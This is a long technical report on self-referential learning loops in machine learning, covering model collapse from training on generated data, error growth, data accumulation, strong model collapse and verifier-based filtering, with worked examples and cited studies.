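# Learning systems that train or modify themselves: when they degrade and when they stay stable

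## What is a self-referential learning system, and what counts as degrading?

A machine-learning system gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples or feedback. People normally supply both, for instance by collecting and labeling photographs or grading the system's answers. A self-referential learning system supplies some of this material itself. It may train on text it wrote, grades it gave its own answers, or games against earlier copies of itself. In more radical designs, it also changes its own learning procedure. Some of these systems have improved for a long time, while others have degraded severely within a few hundred training steps.

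The idea goes back at least to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), he proposed in 1987 that evolution could improve the learning procedure along with the solutions it generates, and in 1993 he described a network that learns to modify its own weights.

### Some vocabulary

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means finding weights that make the function perform a given task. The trainer picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples, and then usually applies gradient descent. This method calculates whether a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. A language model trained this way predicts the next token (a word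 or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing one token after another from its predictions.

A model can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers measure it on held-out test data, which are examples not used in training. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls success on unseen data "generalization". The usual sign of trouble is that the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples starts to rise.

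In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of copying example answers. It acts in an environment, such as a game or a maths exercise, and receives a number as its reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward might be 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise, but it might also come from a much less reliable source, including the model itself.

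### The loop and the scale

A self-referential loop is a learning process in which what the system produces in one round affects how it learns in the next. A round is one pass through the loop. When each round trains a new model on the previous one's output, the rounds are called generations. These loops can exist without anyone intending them. Google's glossary gives an example under "feedback loop", in which a film recommender influences what people watch, which then influences later recommenders.

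This definition is wider than some in the literature. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-improvement" only for processes that run without continuous human supervision and in which each round builds on the one before. A loop as defined here may include people, and it may make the system worse. The paper does allow a self-improving system to contain outside parts, such as a separate teacher model or an automatic checker. In this report, an anchor is any input to the loop that the system did not produce. One important kind of anchor is a verifier, a check that does not rely on the model's own assessment, such as a proof checker or a test suite.

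The table orders loops by how much of its own learning the system controls.

| What the system supplies | An everyday counterpart | What can still come from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its data | Someone copies a recipe from their own last copy, never from the book | Human-written text kept in the mix |
| Its grades | A pupil marks their own homework | An answer key |
| Its opponents | A chess player plays both sides of the board | The rules of chess |
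| Its problems | A pupil writes their own practice exam | An interpreter that runs the code and returns the result |
| Its update rule | A student changes how they study according to how the last method went | The tasks that score the new rule |
| Its weights | A forgetful person lives by a notebook and edits it as the notebook instructs | Error signals from the task |
| Its code | A workshop machines new parts for its own lathes | A fixed set of tests |

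All training changes weights, but the systems in the rows for update rules and weights differ from most in what determines the change. Most systems use a hand-written formula. A learned optimizer replaces that formula with a neural network, and in a self-referential weight matrix, the network's own outputs specify changes to all of its weights while it runs.

Real systems often fit several rows. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes models that generate tasks, solve them, construct the tests and judge the results. Two systems in the same row can also have very different anchors. Absolute Zero and R-Zero both have a language model set problems for training, but according to the comparison in *A-RSI* (2026), Absolute Zero runs code to settle the answers while R-Zero takes its labels from the model. The scale therefore shows what a system produces for itself, but its remaining anchors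 have to be identified separately.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes a similar distinction, classifying 1,250 papers by what a system improves and who validates the improvement. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal drives the loop and people still audit the outcome, so there is little evidence about loops that people don't audit.

### How an error grows or dies out

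The simplest model of a loop tracks one number, the error e. Each round passes on a fraction or multiple g of the old error and adds some fresh error s:

new e = g·e + s

Suppose each round multiplies the existing error e by a gain g and adds new error s. With g = 0.9, s = 1 and no initial error, the error is 1 after one round, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three. It reaches about 6.5 after ten rounds and 9.95 after fifty, and settles at 10. If the error starts at 50, it falls to the same level. The error stops changing when e = g·e + s, which gives e = s/(1 − g), or 10s when g is 0.9.

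When g = 1.1, the error is 1, 2.1 and 3.31 after the first three rounds, more than 15 after ten and more than 1,160 after fifty, and it never levels off. When g = 1, the error also grows without limit, but more slowly, by s every round.

Reducing s, the error added in each round, helps a loop with low gain but barely helps one with high gain. Halving s halves the resting level at g = 0.9, but at g = 1.1 it only delays the error's growth by about seven rounds. When g is close to 1, a small increase can raise the resting level sharply. For example, moving g from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 10s to 100s.

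The same form appears in the theory of models whose predictions alter the data they later train on. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that each retraining multiplies the error by at most ρ, where ρ is below 1, and sampling noise then adds to it. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) proves that if retraining shrinks errors by a factor α and no round adds more than η, the long-run error is at most η/(1 − α). Both results assume conditions under which the loop contracts. The gain is a looser description for a large language model, because the model's errors have many dimensions and the gain can differ between them and drift during training.

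What an anchor typically does is lower g. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work this out exactly for a toy language model that only estimates how often each next word occurs. Every round it sees n samples. A share α of them comes fresh from the true distribution and the previous model generates the rest. The expected squared error R then obeys

R(new) = R₀ + (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)² · R(old)

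where R₀ is the error of the first model, trained on real data alone. The fresh error s is R₀, and the gain is everything that multiplies R(old). For n = 1,000 the formula gives:

| Share of fresh real data | Gain | Error settles at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.999 | 1,000 × R₀ |
| 1% | 0.979 | 48 × R₀ |
| 10% | 0.809 | 5.2 × R₀ |
| 50% | 0.250 | 1.3 × R₀ |
| 100% | 0 | R₀ |

The first one per cent removes about 95% of the eventual error. The top row shows that a model can be ruined even when its error stays bounded: the gain is below 1 and the error settles, but at exactly the expected error of a model that only ever produces one word.

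The same original data can serve as the anchor in every round. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analysed models that retrain each round on that data plus λ times as much generated data. In the ideal case, where the model could in principle match the data perfectly, their bound on the gain is λ/(1 − λ), which is below 1 when λ is below one half. This condition is sufficient for stability near a good starting model, but nobody had shown it to be necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable.

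Engineers can also weaken the feedback without adding outside information. In deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict future reward partly from predictions of future reward. If it uses its own current predictions, each update also changes the target it is trying to match. The standard remedy in Google's glossary is a target network, a stable copy of the main network that makes those predictions instead. This makes training more stable.

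### Five outcomes that share a name

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in generative models trained over generations on generated data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 publications on the subject and found eight definitions, some of them in conflict. For example, two teams disagreed about whether a face generator had collapsed when its error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, counted any rise in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth, so they took the levelling-off as evidence that collapse had not happened. For self-referential loops in general, it is more useful to distinguish five outcomes, since each needs its own measurement.

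Divergence occurs when g ≥ 1, and it means the error keeps growing. It shows up in the loss on held-out real data if the experiment runs for enough rounds. In the worked example above, the stable loop is at 2.71 after three rounds and the unstable one is at 3.31, so they would be hard to tell apart if the experiment ended there.

A loop can also lose variety while its average score looks fine or even improves. Entropy measures this variety. A policy that chooses evenly among eight actions has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. For problem-solving, a loss of variety can be detected by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. *RESTRAIN* (2025) points out that pass@k can be high even where the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model solves every problem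 in a set one time in four, so its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@8 is 90%. If training then makes it always solve half the problems and never solve the others, pass@1 doubles to 50%, which looks like success to anyone tracking only single attempts, but pass@8 falls to 50%.

A system plateaus when its held-out accuracy stops changing. A loop with g below 1 plateaus when it reaches its resting level. Whether this counts as failure depends on that level and on what the builders promised. A flat stretch alone is weak evidence that the system has stopped improving because, according to Google's glossary, loss can stay nearly constant for many iterations and then start to fall again.

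The proxy gap is the difference between the score the loop optimizes and true performance. Tracking its growth requires plotting both scores, using true answers that the loop never trains on. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) did this for a language model that was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to the same question. The gap between reward and accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15, whereas in a run with true labels it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10. Accuracy was of little use as a warning because it was indistinguishable between the two runs through step 15.

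A rising training score therefore does not rule out degradation, because the loop helps produce the score. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) observes that under a majority-vote reward, a model that gives the same answer to every question gets the maximum reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

A model can degrade even when its reward has no proxy gap. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Lin in which a model was trained to write code under a truthful pass-or-fail reward. Its pass@1 climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero, and limiting how far the weights or policy could move did not prevent this. Since the reward was accurate, the collapse came from the training dynamics.

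Cycling occurs mainly when a system supplies its own opponents. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might always play rock. Its successor learns to beat it by always playing paper, the next learns to play scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each new version wins every game against the one before, so this win rate doesn't show that three rounds of training have achieved nothing. To detect the cycle, the builders have to keep the old versions and play each new one against all of them.

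## Why do generative models collapse on their own output?

The simplest self-referential loop feeds back only data. Researchers train a generative model on real examples, use it to produce a new dataset of the same size, discard the old dataset and train the next model on the new one. Only the first model trains on real data, so later models can't recover information that an earlier one loses. AI developers seldom train this way. They tend to keep old data and add to it, which changes the outcome considerably. The "replace" loop is still worth studying because it shows the effect of generated data when nothing counteracts it.

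Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, divide the damage into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses the rare items at the edges, or tails, of the data. In late collapse, its output has little variety left and barely resembles the original. They trace the process to three kinds of error:

- Statistical error arises because every dataset is a finite sample, which by chance misrepresents the model that produced it.
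- Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data at all, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps.
- Approximation error comes from imperfect training, for example from the biases of gradient descent or a badly chosen loss.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still uses this division as the standard account. In a loop, an expressivity error on its own does its damage only once, because after a bell curve has replaced the two humps, the next bell curve can match it perfectly. Statistical error, however, returns in every generation, because every generation draws a new sample. It would ruin the loop even if the models and the training were perfect, and in simple cases it can be calculated exactly.

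### How sampling alone removes variety

We can model normally distributed (Gaussian) data, such as people's heights, with two numbers, a mean and a variance. In each generation, we draw M values from the previous model and use their mean and variance as the next model.

The maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the observed sample as probable as possible, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean sits closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, so the estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After k generations:

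expected variance = (1 − 1/M)^k × original variance

With M = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average. About 37% is left after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by M − 1 instead of M. This keeps the expected variance at its original value in every generation, but the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run because the errors multiply. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the variance. A typical run of 20 generations has ten of each and ends with under 6% of its original variance. The average stays at 1 only because of rare runs, such as the one in a million that goes up 20 times in a row and ends with more than 3,000 times its original variance.

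The Gaussian loop has smaller steps but works the same way. With M = 100, the median run has about 36% of its initial variance left after 100 generations if it uses the corrected estimate. It has about 13% left if it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the bias and the multiplication both reduce the variance. This fits the finding in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) that removing estimator bias slows the collapse.

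The mean also drifts. Each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount whose expected square is the current variance divided by M. With the corrected estimate, these expected squares add up to k/M times the original variance after k generations, which grows without limit. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the original data goes to infinity while the variance goes to zero. However, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that in any single run the mean settles at a finite value, because its steps shrink along with the variance. Rare runs again account for the growth in expected distance.

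With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected squared drift of the mean never exceeds the original variance. If collapse is defined as unlimited growth in average error, it therefore occurs under the other estimate but not under this one, although both loops end with a model that repeats a single value.

This collapse is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues prove that the number of generations it takes grows at most roughly in proportion to the sample size, M. For M = 100, a typical run takes about 450 generations to fall below a tenth of its original standard deviation. For M = 70,000, the expected variance under maximum likelihood takes about 48,500 generations to halve. Experimenters saw neural networks collapse within five or ten generations, which sampling error in such a simple model cannot explain.

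### Rare items disappear first

The loss is more abrupt in text, which consists of separate items such as words. Suppose a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model generates 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear and the next model only counts frequencies, that model gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

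Words that survive a round are still at risk in the next one, because their frequency drifts up and down at random. Suresh and colleagues calculate the chance that a word with λ copies in the original data is still present after k generations:

chance of survival ≥ 1 − exp(−λ·g_k), where g₁ = 1 and each later g is 1 − exp(−previous g)

For rare words the bound is nearly exact. It gives:

| Copies in the original data | Present after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
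| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

The time until a word disappears is therefore roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Suresh and colleagues also ran the loop on n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, using Wikipedia text and a million generated tokens per generation. Their bounds, derived for single words, also closely matched the results for longer n-grams.

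If the loop runs long enough, only one item remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability, so a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the whole vocabulary. Biologists use the same mathematics for genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population by chance alone.

Unlike the model in this toy case, real language models give every token a probability above zero, even tokens missing from their training data, so a lost word can in principle return. In practice, its probability may be so small that it never does.

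### Errors that add up

The models in the examples so far learned a distribution, but the loop also damages models that learn to predict one quantity from others. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues for linear regression. The true rule computes a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise. The first model estimates the weights from T examples. It then labels a dataset for the second model, adding new noise of the same size as the original, and the second model does the same for the third.

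Each model's weights equal the previous model's weights plus a new estimation error. The noise is independent from one generation to the next, so the expected squared errors add. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected test error after n generations is

n × σ² × d/(T − d − 1)

With 100 inputs and 1,101 examples, each generation adds 0.1σ² of error, so after ten generations the model's error is as large as the noise. In the error equation e = g·e + s, the gain g is exactly 1 and s is the error of a single fit. The formula also shows that the error added each generation depends on the number of weights estimated per example, so flexible models such as neural networks, which have many weights, degrade more than the two-parameter Gaussian.

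Generating more data in each generation helps, even without outside information. If the dataset in generation i is i times the original size, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of generations. After 100 generations it is about five times the error of one fit, instead of 100 times, but it still grows without limit. In this regression, the error would stay bounded if the dataset grew with the square of the generation number. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) gives a stricter condition for a simple diffusion model, a type that creates images by removing noise step by step. The sample has to grow with the fourth power of the generation number, so the tenth generation would need 10,000 times the original data.

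### The first language-model experiments

In a paper published in *Nature* in July 2024 (preprint 2023), Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights. They measured its perplexity, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. On wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles, the model scored 115 before any further training and 34 after training on the real articles.

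They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, in five runs. With no original data kept for training, perplexity on real test text rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

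One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a confused but relevant passage about revival architecture. By generation 5 the continuation was a long list of languages, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. Shumailov and colleagues penalized repeated phrases to test whether repetition caused the decline. The models did worse, with perplexity about twice the original.

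A growing share of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts. But the text also developed a growing tail of sequences that the original model would almost never have produced. The models were therefore both losing rare material and adding their own errors, and the Gaussian calculation covers only part of this.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than its fame suggests. The theory assumes random sampling, but Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and so favors common text from the outset. Even the worst runs stayed well below the starting perplexity of 115, which means the models retained much of what they had learned about the articles. Shumailov and colleagues expected larger models trained from scratch to collapse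 too, but did not test this because of the cost.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues later trained small models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, from scratch on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment measures drift from a fixed starting dataset, not from human writing. When each new model trained only on its predecessor's stories, test loss rose over five generations for every model size. It rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0; a lower temperature makes likely tokens even likelier. By generation 8, the largest model produced invented words such as "possibilitant". Generating a larger replacement dataset each time slowed the degradation but did not stop it.

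The pattern varied with the kind of data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on the shapes of 40,000 drug molecules. Its loss jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then changed little, which looks more like a one-time decline than a compounding error. A face generator in the same study kept getting worse until all its faces looked alike.

### Image generators and the price of picking the best

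In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024; preprint July 2023) ran the loop on larger image models. They trained StyleGAN2, a face generator, on 70,000 photographs, then trained each new generation from scratch on 70,000 images generated by the one before. They did the same with a diffusion model and 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

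Both measures fell steadily. Faint cross-hatching in the first faces became more prominent with each generation and was obvious by the fifth. The digits were illegible by the tenth.

Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the drift to finite samples, but their experiments do not separate the three kinds of error. The cross-hatching suggests that flaws in the model matter too, and they describe it as a possible fingerprint of the network's architecture. When they ran the loop on a mixture of 25 Gaussian clusters, using a model of exactly the right form, the model lost its clusters gradually over about 2,000 generations. The experiments are not directly comparable because their sample sizes and dimensions differ, but the result is consistent with the view that statistical error builds up slowly in a well-matched model and that the rapid collapse of neural networks has additional causes.

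People usually publish an image generator's best results, or use settings that favor typical, good-looking images over unusual ones. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this bias with a number λ, where 1 means unbiased sampling and lower values mean stronger selection. With λ at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose instead of falling, but recall fell even faster than with unbiased sampling, and the overall distance from the real data still grew. The digits remained realistic, but the model eventually produced little more than one version of each.

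In the Gaussian model, selection multiplies the variance by λ in every generation. At λ = 0.7, about 17% of the variance is left after five generations and under 3% after ten, however large the samples are. Selection also keeps the mean from wandering far, because its steps shrink quickly. With 100 samples per generation and λ = 0.7, the mean typically ends up only 0.15 standard deviations from where it started. Each image therefore stays close to the center of the real data, so someone inspecting one image at a time would see nothing wrong.

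Both language-model studies introduced the same bias, one through beam search and the other through low-temperature sampling. This bias probably causes collapse faster than the other mechanisms described here, and it is also the easiest to mistake for progress.

### Beyond shrinking variance

Variance is a crude measure of variety, since images can differ in many independent ways. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) measured how many independent directions carry most of the variation in a model's output. They compare the feedback loop to *I Am Sitting in a Room*, a 1969 work in which the composer Alvin Lucier played a recording of his voice into a room, recorded the result and repeated the process until only the room's resonant frequencies remained. They use the term "neural resonance" for a loop that settles into a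 small set of directions and then preserves them.

Vats and colleagues argue that resonance requires two conditions. The loop has to shrink most directions of variation, and it has to be ergodic, meaning that it ends in the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. The word-counting loop above is not ergodic, because chance decides which item survives. Diffusion models, by contrast, add random noise whenever they generate an image, so no image ever has a probability of exactly zero. The paper works out the proof of ergodicity only for a model with fixed weights. It states, but does not show, that the proof extends to models retrained in every generation.

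Their retrained models behaved quite differently depending on the data and on whether the models received labels:

| Data and training | Generations | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits, with labels | 100 | Settled after about 90; digits recognizable but repetitive |
| MNIST digits, without labels | 100 | Still drifting away from the real data at the end |
| Photographs of five animal groups, with labels | 10 | Most objects unrecognizable within five, then textures and blobs of color |

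Vats and colleagues attribute the difference between digits and photographs to compressibility, because a few directions are enough to describe a digit, while an animal photograph needs many more. The labels seem to have had a weak stabilizing effect, since they gave each new model the information that there were ten kinds of digit. The run without labels had not settled after 100 generations, which is a problem for the theory, or at least an open case.

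Vats and colleagues held a diffusion model's weights fixed and repeatedly fed it features of its own images. On digits, the images within each class spread further apart even as the total number of independent directions in which the images varied fell. Monitoring only the spread within classes would have shown growing variety while the output was varying in fewer ways.

Text can also keep its quality while losing variety. Vats and colleagues describe an experiment by Briesch and colleagues, who trained language models from scratch on logical expressions, which a program can check for correctness. Correctness improved over the early generations, but diversity fell to nearly zero within 50 generations.

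Model collapse is close to irreversible inside a closed loop, because later models have no source for what earlier ones lost, but a model can partly recover once real data becomes available again. Xie and Hu's claim that collapse is generally irreversible and recovery nearly impossible is therefore too strong outside a closed loop. In another experiment that Vats and colleagues describe, Bohacek and Farid retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion on faces it had generated until its output was badly distorted, then trained it for five more passes on real images only. Average image quality partly recovered and the match between images and their descriptions mostly recovered, but some distortions remained.

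## How much real or checked data prevents collapse?

When developers keep their old data and add synthetic data to it, the original examples remain but make up a shrinking share of the total. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether this is enough to prevent collapse, partly because they define collapse differently.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed accumulation in linear regression, where replacing the data adds the same amount of error every generation. Suppose the latest model labels T new examples, and the next model trains on these and on everything before them. The latest model is already the best fit to the old examples. It also produced the new labels, so only the random noise in the new batch can move the fit. In generation i, this batch makes up 1/i of the data. It therefore shifts the weights by 1/i of the usual estimation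 error, which adds 1/i² of the usual squared error. With d inputs and noise variance σ², the expected test error after n generations is

σ² × d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. In the earlier example, with 100 inputs and 1,101 examples per generation, the error after ten generations is 0.155σ² if the old data is kept, compared with σ² if it is discarded. The bound holds even though real data makes up only 1% of the total after 100 generations.

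In the error equation e = g·e + s, accumulating data leaves the gain g at 1 and shrinks the fresh error s each round. Later models therefore drift less and less, but they never correct the first model's error.

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, argue that the same factor holds for a wide class of statistical models. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, solve the loop for normally distributed data. The variance shrinks to zero if each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. If the loop instead keeps all its data and adds 100 samples per generation, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original. With ten samples per generation, it levels off at 84%.

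These proofs assume a model of the right form, so that sampling is the only source of error. Neural networks make other errors too, but keeping the old data also helped the small language models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on children's stories. The table shows their loss on held-out stories:

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, data added | Generation 4, data replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
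| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, about 125 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The loss in the third column may have fallen because later models trained for more steps, rather than because the synthetic stories taught them anything. Each model made one pass over its data, so a larger dataset meant more training steps, and these models were undertrained. In a run on a fifth of the stories, making three passes instead of one cut the first generation's loss from 2.56 to 1.99. Dataset size doesn't explain why the models avoided collapse, though, because the small GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 when its replacement datasets grew at the same rate.

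The results for other kinds of data were less uniform. A diffusion model of drug molecules kept a roughly constant loss over eight generations. A face generator's error kept rising, although much more slowly than when the old data was replaced. Its faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The model could still reconstruct photographs of people with glasses, so it could still represent glasses even though it had stopped generating them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an image experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which quality fell quickly even though the old data was kept. Each generation in that experiment seems to have added twice as much synthetic data as the existing pool contained.

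### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied whether a model that trains on a mixture of real and synthetic data keeps improving as the dataset grows. In their regression, a share p of the examples follows a wrong rule, and c² is the average squared difference between its answers and the right ones. When the number of examples n is much larger than the number of weights d, the test error is approximately

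σ² × d/n + p² × c²

The first term is sampling error, which more data can make arbitrarily small. The second doesn't depend on n. Even with unlimited data, the model learns a weighted average of the true rule and the wrong one, which is off by p times the difference between them. Developers can give synthetic examples less weight, but any fixed weight above zero leaves some error that more data can't remove.

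This result is the basis for the widely repeated claim that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. The claim is correct in this model, but the floor is very low because the synthetic share is squared. With σ² and c² both equal to 1 and 100 weights, a 1% share puts the floor at 0.0001, and sampling error doesn't fall that far until there are a million training examples. A 10% share raises the floor to 0.01, which matters from about 10,000 examples.

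Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction on small image networks, whose improvement slowed and eventually stopped as the synthetic share rose. They also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on mixtures of machine-written children's stories and imitations of those stories. Moderate amounts of the imitations delayed the gains from more data. They expected the models to stop improving after that but did not observe it, so the evidence that synthetic data stops language models from improving is weaker than the evidence that it slows their progress.

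The floor may also depend on how training uses real and synthetic data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that the floor persists when a standard form of gradient descent trains on the mixture, but that a simple two-stage procedure removes it.

### How both results can be true

After 100 generations, the accumulation loop above has 110,100 examples instead of 1,101, but its error has risen from 0.1σ² to 0.16σ². If all those examples were real, the error would be about 180 times lower. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say the loop has avoided collapse because its error is bounded, but it has collapsed under the definition in *Strong Model Collapse* because a hundred times as much data brought no improvement.

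The two groups also make different assumptions about the errors in synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed, so every additional synthetic example repeats the same mistake. In the accumulation loop, each batch adds its own independent noise, and most of it averages out. Real generators probably produce both kinds of error. A language model that has learned a false claim will repeat it in a million documents, but its random errors will differ from one document to the next.

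Schaeffer and colleagues sort definitions of collapse into three families: rising loss on real data, distortion of the distribution (such as lost tails), and a change in how much additional data helps. The accumulation proofs mainly concern loss, and strong model collapse concerns the value of additional data. Neither shows whether rare material survives, and the missing glasses suggest that some of it is lost.

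Schaeffer and his co-authors forecast that loss will not rise catastrophically in practice, but that models will lose some rare material and additional data may become less valuable. They assume conditions they consider realistic, in which datasets grow, old data stays and synthetic text gets better. Schaeffer also co-wrote both accumulation papers, so the forecast is not neutral, and it depends on synthetic text improving. If c² falls as models improve, the floor that Dohmatob and colleagues derived falls too.

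*Model non-collapse* (2025) studies a model that only estimates how often each item occurs. The model avoids collapse in all the accepted senses if every batch has some fixed, nonzero chance of including fresh real samples. If that chance falls to zero, however slowly, additional data becomes less useful than it would be without synthetic samples. An archive of old human text can therefore keep the error bounded, but continued improvement requires a steady supply of new human text.

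### A fixed training budget

Accumulation takes more compute with each generation, since the hundredth model has to train on 100 times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues tested a version that takes less compute, keeping all data in a pool but training each model on a random sample of constant size. They ran it in five settings, including language-model pretraining. The loss was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

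The regression argument suggests this happens because each model's batch is a smaller share of the pool than the one before. Each model still has the sampling error of a small dataset, but its errors affect later models less.

In a separate experiment, Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples or their share matters more. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 on many mixtures of human-made and synthetic instruction data, for one round each. Both mattered, but the number explained more of the variation in loss (59%, against 34% for the share). With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a similar number of synthetic examples helped. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always did harm. Real data alone could even do better than a mixture with ten times as many real examples. These results support the concern behind strong model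 collapse, even though they come from researchers who think that collapse is avoidable.

### Checking the data first

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it, for instance with a stronger model, a test or human reviewers. A good filter adds outside information, so it can prevent the damage rather than just slow it.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested filters for synthetic data on models that learn arithmetic. Without a filter, a model trained on 10 million synthetic samples did worse than the model that generated them, even though the generator had learned from only a fiftieth as many examples. They rated filters on a scale from 0.5 for random selection to 1 for perfect selection. With 10 million samples, the new model outperformed its generator once the filter scored about 0.6, so a mediocre filter was enough for one round of training.

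Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds of training with an imperfect verifier. In their regression, the verifier has its own estimate of the true weights and accepts an example only if the label is close enough to what this estimate predicts. The model's labels scatter around its own predictions, so after filtering, the average label lies between the model's prediction and the verifier's. Training on these labels moves the next model toward the verifier's estimate.

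Each round of verification multiplies the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's by a factor ρ below 1, apart from sampling noise, which disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Verification therefore brings the gain below 1, which accumulation does not. But the model converges to the verifier's estimate, which may differ from the truth. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence without changing the estimate the model reaches.

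Suppose the true value of a weight is 0, the model starts at 3, and the verifier's estimate is −1. If ρ is 0.8, the model's distance from the verifier's estimate shrinks by 20% each round, from 4 to 3.2 to 2.56. After six rounds the model is at 0.05, and anyone who stopped there would conclude that the verifier was excellent. With more rounds, the model passes 0 and ends near −1. A model that started at 0.5 would also end near −1, farther from the true value than it began.

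Even a perfect verifier needs many rounds, because one round of filtering moves the model only part of the way to the true weights. The proof also assumes that a single true set of weights exists, that it lies within the range the verifier allows, and that the inputs follow a design that simplifies the math. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model.

In one study's main experiment, researchers trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The verifier, a network trained to recognise real digits, kept the most realistic 10% of the images for each digit. Filtering each digit separately prevented the easiest ones from crowding out the rest. The best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits.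 Without the filter, quality fell sharply.

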